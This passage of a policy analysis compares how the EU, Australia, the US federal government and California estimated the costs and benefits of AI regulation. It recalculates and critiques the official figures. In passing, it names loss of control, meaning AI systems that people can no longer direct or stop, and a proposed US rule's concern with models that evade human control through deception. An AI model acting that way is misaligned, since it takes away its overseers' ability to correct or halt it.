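CEPS replied in September that Mueller had misused its study. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he had probably multiplied the 17% by all forecast AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The study's own figures support this, because its yearly costs for that period add up to €31.3 billion if every AI system is covered and nothing is subtracted for what companies already do. That sum includes 2021, when the law was only a draft.

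How much each assumption contributes can be worked out from the same forecasts:

| Assumptions, 2021–2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| All systems high-risk, no allowance for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| 35% high-risk, no allowance | €11.0 billion |
| 10% high-risk, no allowance | €3.1 billion |
| 10% high-risk, with the study's allowance | €2.4 billion |
| 10% high-risk, at the Commission's €6,500 per system | €0.7 billion |

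Nearly all of the gap comes from the high-risk share. Mueller said in WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depended on this share. He argued that more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, would count as high-risk. CEPS answered that the draft law covered particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not all school software.

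CEPS is right about this. Even on Mueller's reading of the law, the total would have been about €11 billion, because the other two-thirds of the economy would have been exempt from the main requirements. The claim about investment is also weak. A 17% rise in the cost of some projects would not necessarily cut investment by nearly the same percentage, because the effect depends on how investors respond.

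Mueller had a better case on quality management systems. According to WIRED, Commission staff said that including their cost would be "misleading", because most companies making AI already had one. CEPS accepted that the costs were relevant, especially for small companies, but objected that its figures differed from Mueller's €400,000, and guessed that he had added the yearly €71,400 to the highest set-up cost. The study does the same sum, giving a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 employees with no quality system. "Up to €400,000" therefore fairly describes the worst case, though Mueller was wrong to call such a company typical.

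Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, joined the dispute and asked for a substitute impact analysis. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he questioned the 10% share, the €32 wage and the missing legal fees, and repeated the €400,000 figure as if it were a minimum. He also asked why the Commission had ignored second-order costs, such as small companies deciding not to invest in AI.

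Compliance-cost estimates do not include the value of products that companies decide not to make. Renda and colleagues noted that some companies might avoid high-risk AI to escape the rules, which would lower total compliance costs. A law that drove every supplier out of the market would have a compliance cost of zero. Neither the study nor the Commission estimated the value of the lost products, and Mueller's €31 billion figure also left it out.

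### Benefits without a price

The Commission listed four benefits in the table it sent to the Board: fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, more trust and legal certainty, wider use of AI, and more beneficial applications. It marked the first and last "not quantifiable". The other two were "not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would take much more data or many assumptions. In a footnote elsewhere, the Commission cited an estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. It was sensible to leave this figure out of the table, because it was hundreds of times larger than the costs and would have determined the result of the comparison on its own.

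Officials had no sums to compare, so they judged how well each option would meet four objectives and summarised the results with plus signs. Binding rules for all AI did best on safety and rights. The preferred option did less well on those but better on creating a single European market, because companies outside the high-risk category could use the codes of conduct to show that their products were trustworthy. Officials rejected rules for all AI mainly because such rules would burden companies whose products posed little or no risk.

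The Commission had a principled reason not to put a monetary value on fundamental rights. It gave the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if the supplier did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. It wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination prevails over the lost business. On this view, a right limits what companies may do, whether or not the benefits of respecting it exceed the cost.

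The same argument does not work for safety. The Commission said the rules would reduce deaths, injuries and damage to property, and governments routinely put a price on all three. But it had no estimate of how many accidents AI would cause or how many the rules would prevent. A breakeven analysis would not have needed those estimates. If compliance and verification cost €600 million in 2025, the top of the Commission's range, the rules would break even by preventing harm worth about €1.30 per person in the EU that year.

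The Commission did estimate a benefit in euros when it analysed the AI liability directive. This 2022 proposal, since withdrawn, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court. The Commission expected the AI market to grow by €500 million to €1.1 billion as the law became clearer, and insurance premiums to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) gave a positive opinion with reservations. It doubted the figures because the economists who produced them had not modelled the options the Commission was considering, and because the claim that companies would gain overall seemed to contradict what companies had said. The figures also included no estimate of the benefit to the people the directive was meant to help, who would otherwise go without compensation, because most of the products in question were not yet on the market.

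### General-purpose models and catastrophic harm

None of these figures covers the adopted AI Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose models, the part of the law that matters most for frontier developers. These models can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Makers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Parliament and the Council added these duties during negotiations, after the Commission had finished its analysis. The Commission's 2021 options and cost tables include no separate obligations for such models.

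The cost model would have been a poor fit for the later duties on AI models in any case. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users, and that work further up the supply chain would be covered once it reached the market in such a product. The later duties fall on the maker of an AI model, whatever others build with it. The method also scales compliance costs with development costs. An AI model that cost €170 million to develop would count as a thousand ordinary systems and would cost €29 million to bring into compliance, though the tasks behind that figure, such as 27 hours of work on human oversight, were meant for a single ordinary product.

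The calculation also leaves out catastrophic harm. Officials discussed safety in terms of death, injury and damage from AI in products, services and critical utilities. They gave no probability or cost estimate for a larger disaster, and the table of benefits has no entry for one. This is not surprising, since they did not put a monetary value on everyday accidents either. As a result, legislators had no official figures to start from when they turned to systemic risk two years later.

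### The 2025 omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act. It would tie the start of most high-risk rules, then due in August 2026 and August 2027, to the availability of technical standards and other support. It would also extend some concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones, and drop the duty to register systems used in high-risk areas but judged by their suppliers not to be high-risk. It would make governments, instead of companies, responsible for promoting knowledge of AI among staff.

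The Commission expected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for companies, national authorities and the public. It would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for new supervisory work, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs, while national authorities would have less to do.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact analysis of the amendments. It said they were technical and concerned rules already agreed, and that there were no options it "could meaningfully" test and compare. It published a staff paper on the reasons for the amendments, the savings and the views of those affected, which drew in many places on the 2021 analysis. It is not unusual for EU proposals to lack such analysis. *Economic consequences of EU legislation* (2025), by the Council of the EU, found no estimate of the costs to business for 56% of the proposals then before the Council.

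The European Commission could have compared a fixed delay with one that depended on standards, or a delay for all high-risk systems with a delay for only some, so the argument that there was nothing to compare is unconvincing. These choices affect how long people go without the protection the Act was supposed to give them. Companies have a good case for waiting, since it is expensive to comply with rules before the technical details are settled. But the Commission described the proposal as a saving that would not lower protection. It had never put a value on the harm the high-risk rules would prevent, so it had no figure for the harm a delay would do to the public.

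The explanatory memorandum also does not say what period the savings cover. If they are yearly, they are oddly large, because a set of supposedly technical changes would save about as much as the Commission had once expected the high-risk rules to cost in total (€100 million to €500 million for compliance in 2025). Either the original estimate was too low or the new one measures something different, such as savings over several years or for a wider group. The savings estimate also applies only to the Commission's proposal, so any changes that the Parliament and the Council made in 2026 would need a separate calculation.

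## What did Australia's Productivity Commission calculate before advising against AI-specific law?

Australia's Productivity Commission estimated what AI would be worth, and then advised the government to pass AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It did not estimate the cost of any such rule, as British and European officials did, or the harm one might prevent.

The Productivity Commission took its position on regulation before it made its estimate. In *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, a set of three research papers from 2024, it advised Australia to see how far existing laws cover AI before writing new ones, because rules out of step with other countries' could lead AI suppliers to bypass Australia. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Commission to find reforms that would raise productivity and to measure their benefits where possible. His terms of reference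 did not mention the risks of AI. The Commission responded with *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), publishing an interim report in August and the final report in December.

### From 20% of tasks to A$116 billion

Multifactor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined. Published estimates of how much AI will raise it over a decade range from 0.5% to 13%. The Commission started with the lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), and revised two of his assumptions. His calculation and the Commission's both use Hulten's theorem. In that theorem, the gain for the whole economy equals the share of activity affected multiplied by the gain in that activity.

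| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Labour saved on those tasks | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| **Gain for the whole economy** | **0.53%** | **2.3%** |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated the share of image-recognition tasks that a single American firm could profitably automate at 2022 prices. The Commission thought this too low, because computing is getting cheaper and most firms can rent a ready-made system. It assumed that half of all uses would be custom-built and half ready-made, and that 50% of the custom-built uses and 90% of the ready-made ones would be profitable, for an average of 70%.

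The other revision concerns equipment. In experiments, workers using AI saved about 27% of their labour on easy tasks. Acemoglu assumed 7% for hard ones, which gives the average of 21.5%. He then multiplied by labour's share of income, since saving a worker's time does not save the machines the worker uses. The Commission replied that AI often saves both. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. It assumed that half of uses save labour alone and half save labour and capital:

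½ × 53% × 21.5% + ½ × 21.5% = 16.4%

The Commission converted a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity into a gain in output per hour worked by dividing it by labour's share of income, 0.53, which gives about 4.3%. Applied to Australia's GDP, 4.3% is A$116 billion, or A$4,400 a person.

The Commission's A$116 billion is 4.3% of one year's GDP, so it is the yearly gain once AI has had its full effect. The Commission described it as extra GDP "over the next decade", but in the same appendix it values a 0.5% rise in labour productivity from better use of data at A$13 billion "annually", which is consistent with a yearly figure. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) took the A$116 billion for a ten-year total in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. If the gain from AI built up evenly, the total over ten years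 would be about A$640 billion.

The result depends heavily on the two revisions, as a recalculation from the Commission's equations shows:

| Assumption changed | Productivity gain | Extra GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
| AI pays for 23% of suitable tasks | 0.8% | A$38 billion |
| AI pays for 50% | 1.6% | A$83 billion |
| AI pays for 90% | 3.0% | A$149 billion |
| AI saves labour only | 1.6% | A$80 billion |
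| AI always saves capital too | 3.0% | A$152 billion |

Both half-and-half splits are judgements without supporting data. Still, 2.3% is a cautious figure. Most other forecasts are higher, and the Commission notes that the experiments mostly tested earlier, less capable AI models. It also left out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific discovery, which could eventually matter more than everything in the table.

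### No scenario includes a safety rule

The Commission did not compare an economy under strict AI rules with one under light rules, so none of these numbers depends on regulation. In its modelling summary, it acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms and offers the value of AI as a benchmark instead. The A$116 billion is therefore what AI might be worth to Australia, and it does not show how much of that value a safety rule would remove.

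The Productivity Commission's public announcement of the interim report was much less clear about this. It put the A$116 billion under the heading "Regulating AI for growth", and a few lines later Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could limit "a potentially enormous growth opportunity". A reader could easily conclude that the A$116 billion depended on the decision about regulation.

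Estimating a rule's cost with this model requires knowing how far the rule would reduce the share of suitable tasks for which companies use AI. Each percentage point below 70% removes about A$1.7 billion from yearly GDP by the end of the decade, so a rule that cut the share to 60% would cost about A$17 billion a year. The Commission has no estimate of how much a rule would change the share. A rule could even raise it, since the Commission accepts that consistent regulation promotes trust and makes businesses more willing to adopt AI.

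The Commission's evidence that rules discourage investment comes from studies of the EU's data protection law and statements from Australian companies. The AIIA, which represents technology firms, described a "wait-and-see" effect while the government decided what to do. MYOB, a software company, wanted to know the timetable for the proposed rules and who would be legally responsible. The AIIA preferred to rely on existing law, but both complaints were about uncertainty, and a clear decision to regulate would also have ended the wait.

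Davis and colleagues objected that the Commission had put a dollar value on the benefits of AI but on none of the harms, though some harms can be valued. Australians lost more than A$2 billion to scams in 2024, and losses rose by over 25% in early 2025. From this they suggested that AI could be adding around A$500 million a year to scam losses. That figure attributes the whole rise to AI, which probably overstates AI's effect. Their other main example is Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, which they concede was not an AI system. It was meant to save the government A$1.7 billion and led to A$2.4 billion in payouts.

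Even a rough harm figure makes a breakeven analysis possible. A rule that prevented the entire A$500 million of extra scam losses and had no other benefit would break even if it reduced the share of tasks where companies use AI from 70% to 69.7%. This is only an illustration, because GDP and fraud losses are not strictly comparable, but it shows that even a small productivity effect would matter a great deal. Davis and colleagues asked the Commission for a full cost-benefit analysis of a permissive approach, a prescriptive one like the EU's, and their own middle course. The final report does not include that analysis.

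Departments that rely on the report could repeat this omission in their impact analyses, because the report would give them a large figure for the value of AI but nothing to weigh against it when they assess a particular rule.

### The case for using existing law first

The Productivity Commission's argument against AI-specific law is stronger than its estimate and does not depend on it. The Commission argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI made both much cheaper. The Commission concludes that governments should concentrate on the risk that AI adds.

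The Commission also prefers technology-neutral rules. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies to every employer, while a rule about AI hiring software leaves a loophole for those who discriminate by other means. The AI-specific rule may also become outdated when the technology changes. The Commission points to a 2024 law on deepfakes as an example to follow. That law made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

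The Commission therefore wants regulators to look for gaps in existing law before anyone writes a general AI law. They should ask how people are using AI, how much risk this adds, and whether current rules already deal with it. If they find a gap, the government should first try to amend the existing law, then consider a new technology-neutral law, and use AI-specific rules only if neither would work. Waiting to see what other countries do doesn't help much, because they disagree. By the Commission's count, places with broad AI laws produce about 35% of the GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

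The Commission does not rule out the last step, technology-specific rules. It gives the example of cars, which must meet Australian design standards before anyone can import them. The government judged that technology-neutral rules would not deal adequately with dangerous defects, and the Commission does not object.

The Productivity Commission relies partly on the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025). The Treasury found that consumer law can generally cope with AI, but recommended clearer definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer" and possibly some technical changes to manufacturers' legal defences. In its example, a small business rents a chatbot for A$1,000 a month. If the chatbot misleads customers, the business is liable to them, but it may be able to recover money from the supplier because the product was not fit for its purpose.

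The Treasury was less sure about psychological harm. Some respondents worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. The courts have not yet applied the law on unsafe goods to psychological harm, and Australia has never recalled a product for causing it. The Treasury thought such rulings and recalls might be possible, and found no evidence to justify a mandatory safety standard for AI products at present.

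The review has no chapter on costs and benefits, and none of its six findings quantifies the harm to consumers or the cost of the proposed amendments. This is normal for a legal review. But the Commission wants such reviews to establish how much additional risk AI creates, and a review can find that the law covers a harm without measuring how common or serious it is.

### Three objections to the mandatory guardrails

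In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI. Companies that develop or use such systems would have to manage risks, test their models, be open about their data and show that they had complied. The Productivity Commission's interim report called for a pause until the reviews of existing law were finished and acted on. By the time of the final report, the government had moved away from the proposal.

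The Productivity Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance but had three objections to making them compulsory. The strongest is that they would cover every high-risk use, even where existing law or a new technology-neutral law could deal with the risk. For example, medical devices that use AI must already meet requirements set by Australia's medicines regulator, and a second set of similar tests would add costs without making patients much safer.

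In reply, Davis and colleagues proposed a quick review of the most serious risks, alongside a framework law with default definitions and duties that other laws could override. The Commission answered that guardrails written during the reviews could not reflect the reviews' findings. That is true of the 2024 proposal, but it is a weaker objection to a law designed to be overridden wherever a better rule exists.

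The Commission also objected that the proposal would treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, possibly including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The missing threshold was a flaw, but the government could have fixed it by choosing one, and a product used by millions of people can still be high-risk.

The third objection, which the Commission added after the interim report, was that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing, instead of outcomes, and so do not directly prevent harm. Rules about outcomes work well when a regulator can identify the harm and make someone pay for it, but less well when the harm is too large for any company to pay for or when nobody can prove what caused it. The Commission itself says that AI's opacity may make causation harder to establish. Design standards for cars, like the guardrails, apply before any accident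 happens.

None of these objections includes a cost estimate. The Commission reports that many large organisations already follow practices similar to the guardrails. If so, both the costs and the benefits of compulsory guardrails would come mainly from companies with weaker practices, and the Commission did not estimate how many such companies exist.

### Loss of control and biological attacks

The Productivity Commission takes its list of harms from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The list includes biological and chemical attacks, as well as loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. On the next page the Commission writes that its examples do not involve "wholly new risks where none existed before", and illustrates this with energy use, copyright, deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion.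 It does not explain how the claim applies to loss of control, and it does not discuss either danger when it sets out how Australia should regulate.

The Commission's own method can be applied to both. Biological attacks are already illegal, and the concern is that AI will make them easier. For crimes of this kind, it recommends better enforcement or heavier penalties first, then AI-specific rules if those are not enough. Heavier penalties are unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing. Tighter controls on laboratory materials would be a technology-neutral alternative, but if those were not enough, the next step would be to require AI companies to keep their models from giving dangerous help.

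The Commission's method leads to AI-specific rules even sooner for loss of control, because no existing offence covers it and a technology-neutral rule is hard to write for a danger that comes from the technology itself. This is similar to car design, where the Commission accepts a specific standard. Its last-resort principle is therefore compatible with safety rules for frontier developers, and could well support them. However, the Commission did not apply its test to the two most serious dangers on its list.

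It is also unclear who else would examine loss of control. The Commission wants the agency that already knows the relevant use of AI to do each review. Loss of control is not a use, so no existing regulator is the obvious one to examine it. Australia's new AI Safety Institute is supposed to monitor emerging risks and work with regulators, which may partly fill the gap.

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, warned the Commission that AI could make terrorist attacks easier and might be developing faster than regulators could respond. The Commission cites both concerns and lists the group among those who opposed delaying mandatory rules until the reviews were complete. It replied that the reviews were urgent and would themselves protect people by making sure existing laws were properly applied. This is a good answer for fraud or discrimination, but not for a danger that no existing law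 addresses. The Gradient Institute (2025), another respondent, accepted that the Commission's approach suits some forms of AI but argued that it does not account for how general-purpose and unpredictable advanced AI is.

### Rules on uses and rules on developers

The Commission would allow AI-specific rules only for particular uses of AI, and it objected to classing powerful general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. This approach could put most duties on the companies that adapt AI for customers and few on the developers that train the models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that this arrangement can make products less safe.

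In their model, a developer first builds an AI system with safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a company that makes medical software, then raises safety to β₁ and sells the product. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is rβ₁, of which the developer receives a share δ. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

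A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The table shows what each would do if they split the revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
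| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because it shares in the revenue. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave all the investment to the specialist. The final product is then slightly less safe than before, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and at the bottom of that range safety falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before.

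Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also prove that a minimum at or above the unregulated safety level never backfires. Suitable rules on both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits, because each can then count on the other to do its part.

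The researchers did not test their theoretical model with data. They treat safety as a single number and assume that customers will pay for it and that companies always obey the rules. But customers may not pay much to prevent a disaster that would mostly affect other people. In that case, developers would invest less in safety without a rule, and a weak rule would have less of that investment to undermine.

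The Commission's advice could also lead to rules on companies other than specialists. The Commission asks regulators to consider which companies can influence a risk, and the Australian Treasury's clearer definition of "manufacturer" is meant to settle what the law already requires of companies along the AI supply chain. But Australia imports much of its AI, and the Commission's 2024 papers concluded that the country's best short-term opportunities lie in adapting and using models, so Australian regulators can reach the specialists most easily. A weak Australian rule would probably not lead a developer with customers worldwide to spend less on safety, though the same rule in several large markets might.

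## How are AI rules assessed in the United States?

The United States has no official cost-benefit analysis of a general AI safety law. Executive agencies must write such analyses when they make rules, but no agency has made a general AI safety rule. Congress could pass a general law without first weighing costs against benefits, and its budget office answers narrower questions. The American evidence therefore comes from a few Commerce Department rules and from California, where a privacy regulator published detailed estimates for its rules on automated decisions.

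### What Congress's budget office estimates

The law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate how nearly every bill approved by a full committee would affect federal finances, according to *CBO's Recent Publications and Work in Progress as of December 31, 2025* (2026). These budget estimates leave out compliance costs and the harm a bill would prevent. In *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), CBO estimated that one AI bill would cost about $1 million over five years if Congress supplied the money, and would not otherwise affect the deficit.

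The CBO also checks whether a bill would force private companies to spend more than a set amount in any year. The threshold is $214 million in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283* (2026), an estimate for a bill from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The CBO expected the bill's new restrictions to affect few people or companies and to cost them far less than that. This check is the closest thing Congress has to a compliance-cost estimate, but it often shows only whether costs are above or below the threshold, and it does not cover benefits.

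In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the most serious federal AI bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make frontier developers disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits, according to ML Strategies, a lobbying firm. The two representatives later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The CBO does not appear to have estimated the cost of either text yet. If a committee approves the bill, the CBO will estimate what federal agencies would spend on it and may judge whether the audits would cost developers more than the threshold.

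### The two executive orders on new rules

Agencies have to satisfy two presidential orders. Executive Order 12866 remains the basis of American regulatory review. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for removal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Officials applied both orders to a rule published in January 2026 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

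Under the older order, an agency can justify a costly rule if it prevents a greater harm. The newer order counts only costs towards the offset, so an agency whose AI safety rule prevented ten times as much harm as it cost would still have to find savings elsewhere, unless the law prohibited this.

The newer order exempts rules with a national security function, so the Commerce Department can restrict chip exports without removing ten other rules. An agency that wanted to require safety tests for consumer chatbots would normally have to remove ten. Export rules are still subject to some analysis under Executive Order 12866, because its foreign-affairs exemption does not cover exports of non-military goods, which include most AI chips.

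### A reporting rule for frontier developers

The federal proposal closest to an AI safety rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) in September 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they planned to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or to acquire a very large computing cluster. Companies would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions about their security measures, who held the trained model, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons.

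The Bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and estimated that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting. It did not convert the hours into money. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, they would cost $1 million a year, less than a tenth of the value that American agencies commonly assign to preventing one death.

The estimate is low mainly because the rule would have required little. Companies would have had to report the tests they had run, but not to run any, fix the problems they found or delay a release. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a law with binding safety standards would cost. The number of companies covered was also likely to grow, since virtually every AI model in use at the time fell below the computing threshold, although the Bureau expected to update the threshold.

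Officials described the benefits only in words. They argued that the armed forces would increasingly depend on advanced AI, and that the government had to know whether these models were reliable, secure against theft and available to defence manufacturers. They also wanted warning of models that hostile groups could use to develop weapons. The rule also covered models that could evade human control through deception. Officials did not estimate how likely any of these dangers was, or how much the reports would reduce them.

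A fuller analysis would have been difficult, because information prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Officials would have needed to estimate the chance that a report revealed a danger unknown to the government, the chance that the government responded in time, and the damage avoided. They could at least have calculated a breakeven point. At a cost of $1 million a year, the rule would have paid for itself if it reduced the yearly probability of a $10 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

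A federal rule on reporting requirements for developing advanced AI models was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

### Chip exports and orders to single companies

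The Commerce Department has acted more forcefully on chips. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the export of trained AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Four months later the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but had not issued one by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Suspending a rule this way avoids the usual drafting and review, in which officials would have had to explain what companies gained and what protection the public lost.

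In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on certain chips for customers in China and Macau, and began to judge licence applications case by case. It cited national security and the need to keep America's technological lead. The previous administration had given much the same reasons for tighter controls. A qualitative argument can support either policy, because selling chips earns American companies money for research but also gives a rival more computing power. To choose between the policies on the evidence, officials would need at least a rough estimate of both effects.

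The department can also act against a single company. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them at the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Executive Order 12866 covers rules that apply generally, so an order to one company can fall outside it. Federal officials could therefore temporarily restrict a leading developer's products without an impact analysis, even though they had estimated the hours companies would spend on a paperwork rule that never took effect.

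### California's first estimate

California requires a full economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Impact Statement*. The agency enforces the state's privacy law, and in 2024 it proposed rules that included yearly cybersecurity audits and assessments of risks to personal data. The rules most relevant to AI covered "automated decisionmaking technology". Businesses that used it for important decisions about people, such as decisions on loans or housing, would have to tell those people beforehand, explain how it worked and usually let them opt out.

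The agency hired outside economists. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the whole package would cost Californian businesses $3.5 billion in its first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of the first-year cost.

The economists reached the $835 million by assuming that a software developer would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. The midpoint is 300 hours:

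300 × $91.14 = $27,342 per business

They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law used such technology. They tried 25%, 50% and 100%, and took the average:

(13,082 + 26,163 + 52,326) ÷ 3 × $27,342 = $835 million

The economists based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts told them about the audits and risk assessments. Neither the hours nor the three percentages came from a survey. Under their assumptions, the figure could be anywhere from $286 million to $1.7 billion, and the average gives the extreme case, in which every business is affected, the same weight as the other two.

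Genest and Williams (2024), two consultants commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the assessment underestimated the costs. Its wage figures left out health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which add 30% or more, and it excluded companies outside California that sell to Californians. Their most important objection was that the economists had priced the software that lets a customer opt out of an automated decision, but not the staff who would have to make the decision instead. If many people opted out, the staff could easily cost more than the software.

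The consultants also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global GDP by 7%, and warned that discouraging even a small part of that gain in California would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Like Australia's A$116 billion figure, the forecast does not show how much of AI's value a particular rule would remove.

### A benefit of $66 billion and an averaging error

Unlike the British and European officials, the Californian economists put a large monetary value on harm prevented. All of it came from cybercrime. They projected that reported losses to Californian businesses would reach $105.2 billion in 2036, assumed that victims report only a fifth of their losses, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total:

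$105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $66.3 billion in 2036

Genest and Williams found a mistake in the growth rates. The economists had divided the total percentage increase in losses from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result. For corporate data breaches this gave 66% a year, which would have multiplied losses by about 35 over that period. Losses had actually risen about sixfold, so the correct rate was 30%. Over the 13 years to 2036, losses grow more than 700-fold at 66% a year and about 30-fold at 30%.

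With the correct rates, reported losses in 2036 fall to $9.2 billion. If the other two assumptions stay the same, the benefit becomes:

$9.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $5.8 billion

This is still more than ten times what the economists expected the rules to cost businesses each year by then. The correction removes over 90% of that year's benefit but doesn't show that the package would do more harm than good. Whether it would depends on the 12.6% figure, which has little support. It comes from an IBM report that compared companies by their shortages of security staff, the complexity of their systems and their failures to follow regulations. None of these comparisons measures the effect of an audit. Genest and Williams added that another study in the economists' bibliography found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks.

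They also found an inconsistency in the baseline. The economists assumed that businesses already obeyed existing laws against unfair practices, so the new risk assessments would mostly require them to organise information they already had. This kept the cost at $6,768 per business. But if businesses were already weighing these risks properly, a new document would prevent little additional crime. Analysts should use the same baseline for costs and benefits, but here the generous assumption about compliance reduced only the costs.

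The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the assessment before the Chamber's consultants did and generally accepted the method. It asked why investment across the state would rise by $257 billion, or nearly 36%, by 2036, and pointed out that the percentages given for tax revenue implied a state budget of about $2 trillion. Both were good points. The huge savings on cybercrime probably explain much of the rise in investment. But the department did not mention the growth rates, which had inflated the main benefit more than tenfold.

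The economists attributed the $66.3 billion in savings to the audits and risk assessments, not to the rules about automated decisions. They described the benefits of notices, explanations and opt-outs in words. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) explained that it could not reliably quantify the benefits to consumers. The AI part of the package therefore had a cost estimate but no monetised benefit, as in Britain and the EU.

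### How the agency narrowed the rules

The agency's board knew the estimated cost when it voted to go ahead with the rules. Opponents then used the figures heavily. In February 2025, eighteen members of the California Legislature cited the $3.5 billion, the $1.0 billion a year and a loss of 98,000 jobs in a letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), that asked the agency to scale back its AI rules. The lead signatory later confirmed that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025).

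The letter was selective. Less than a quarter of the $3.5 billion came from the rules on automated decisions, and more than half from cybersecurity audits. The legislators did not mention the projected benefits, or that the same economic model predicted 241,000 additional jobs by 2036. Neither job figure deserves much confidence, because the later gains depend on the inflated cybercrime savings and the early losses come from a model in which a $3.5 billion cost reduces investment by $31 billion.

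Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board in April, warning of "substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. In May the board voted unanimously to advance a much narrower draft. It applied only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in an important decision. It dropped the rules on behavioural advertising and on using personal data to train such systems, and no longer mentioned artificial intelligence. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the remaining rules on automated decisions as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

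The estimates changed as follows:

| | First estimate (2024) | Revised estimate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered by the rules on automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
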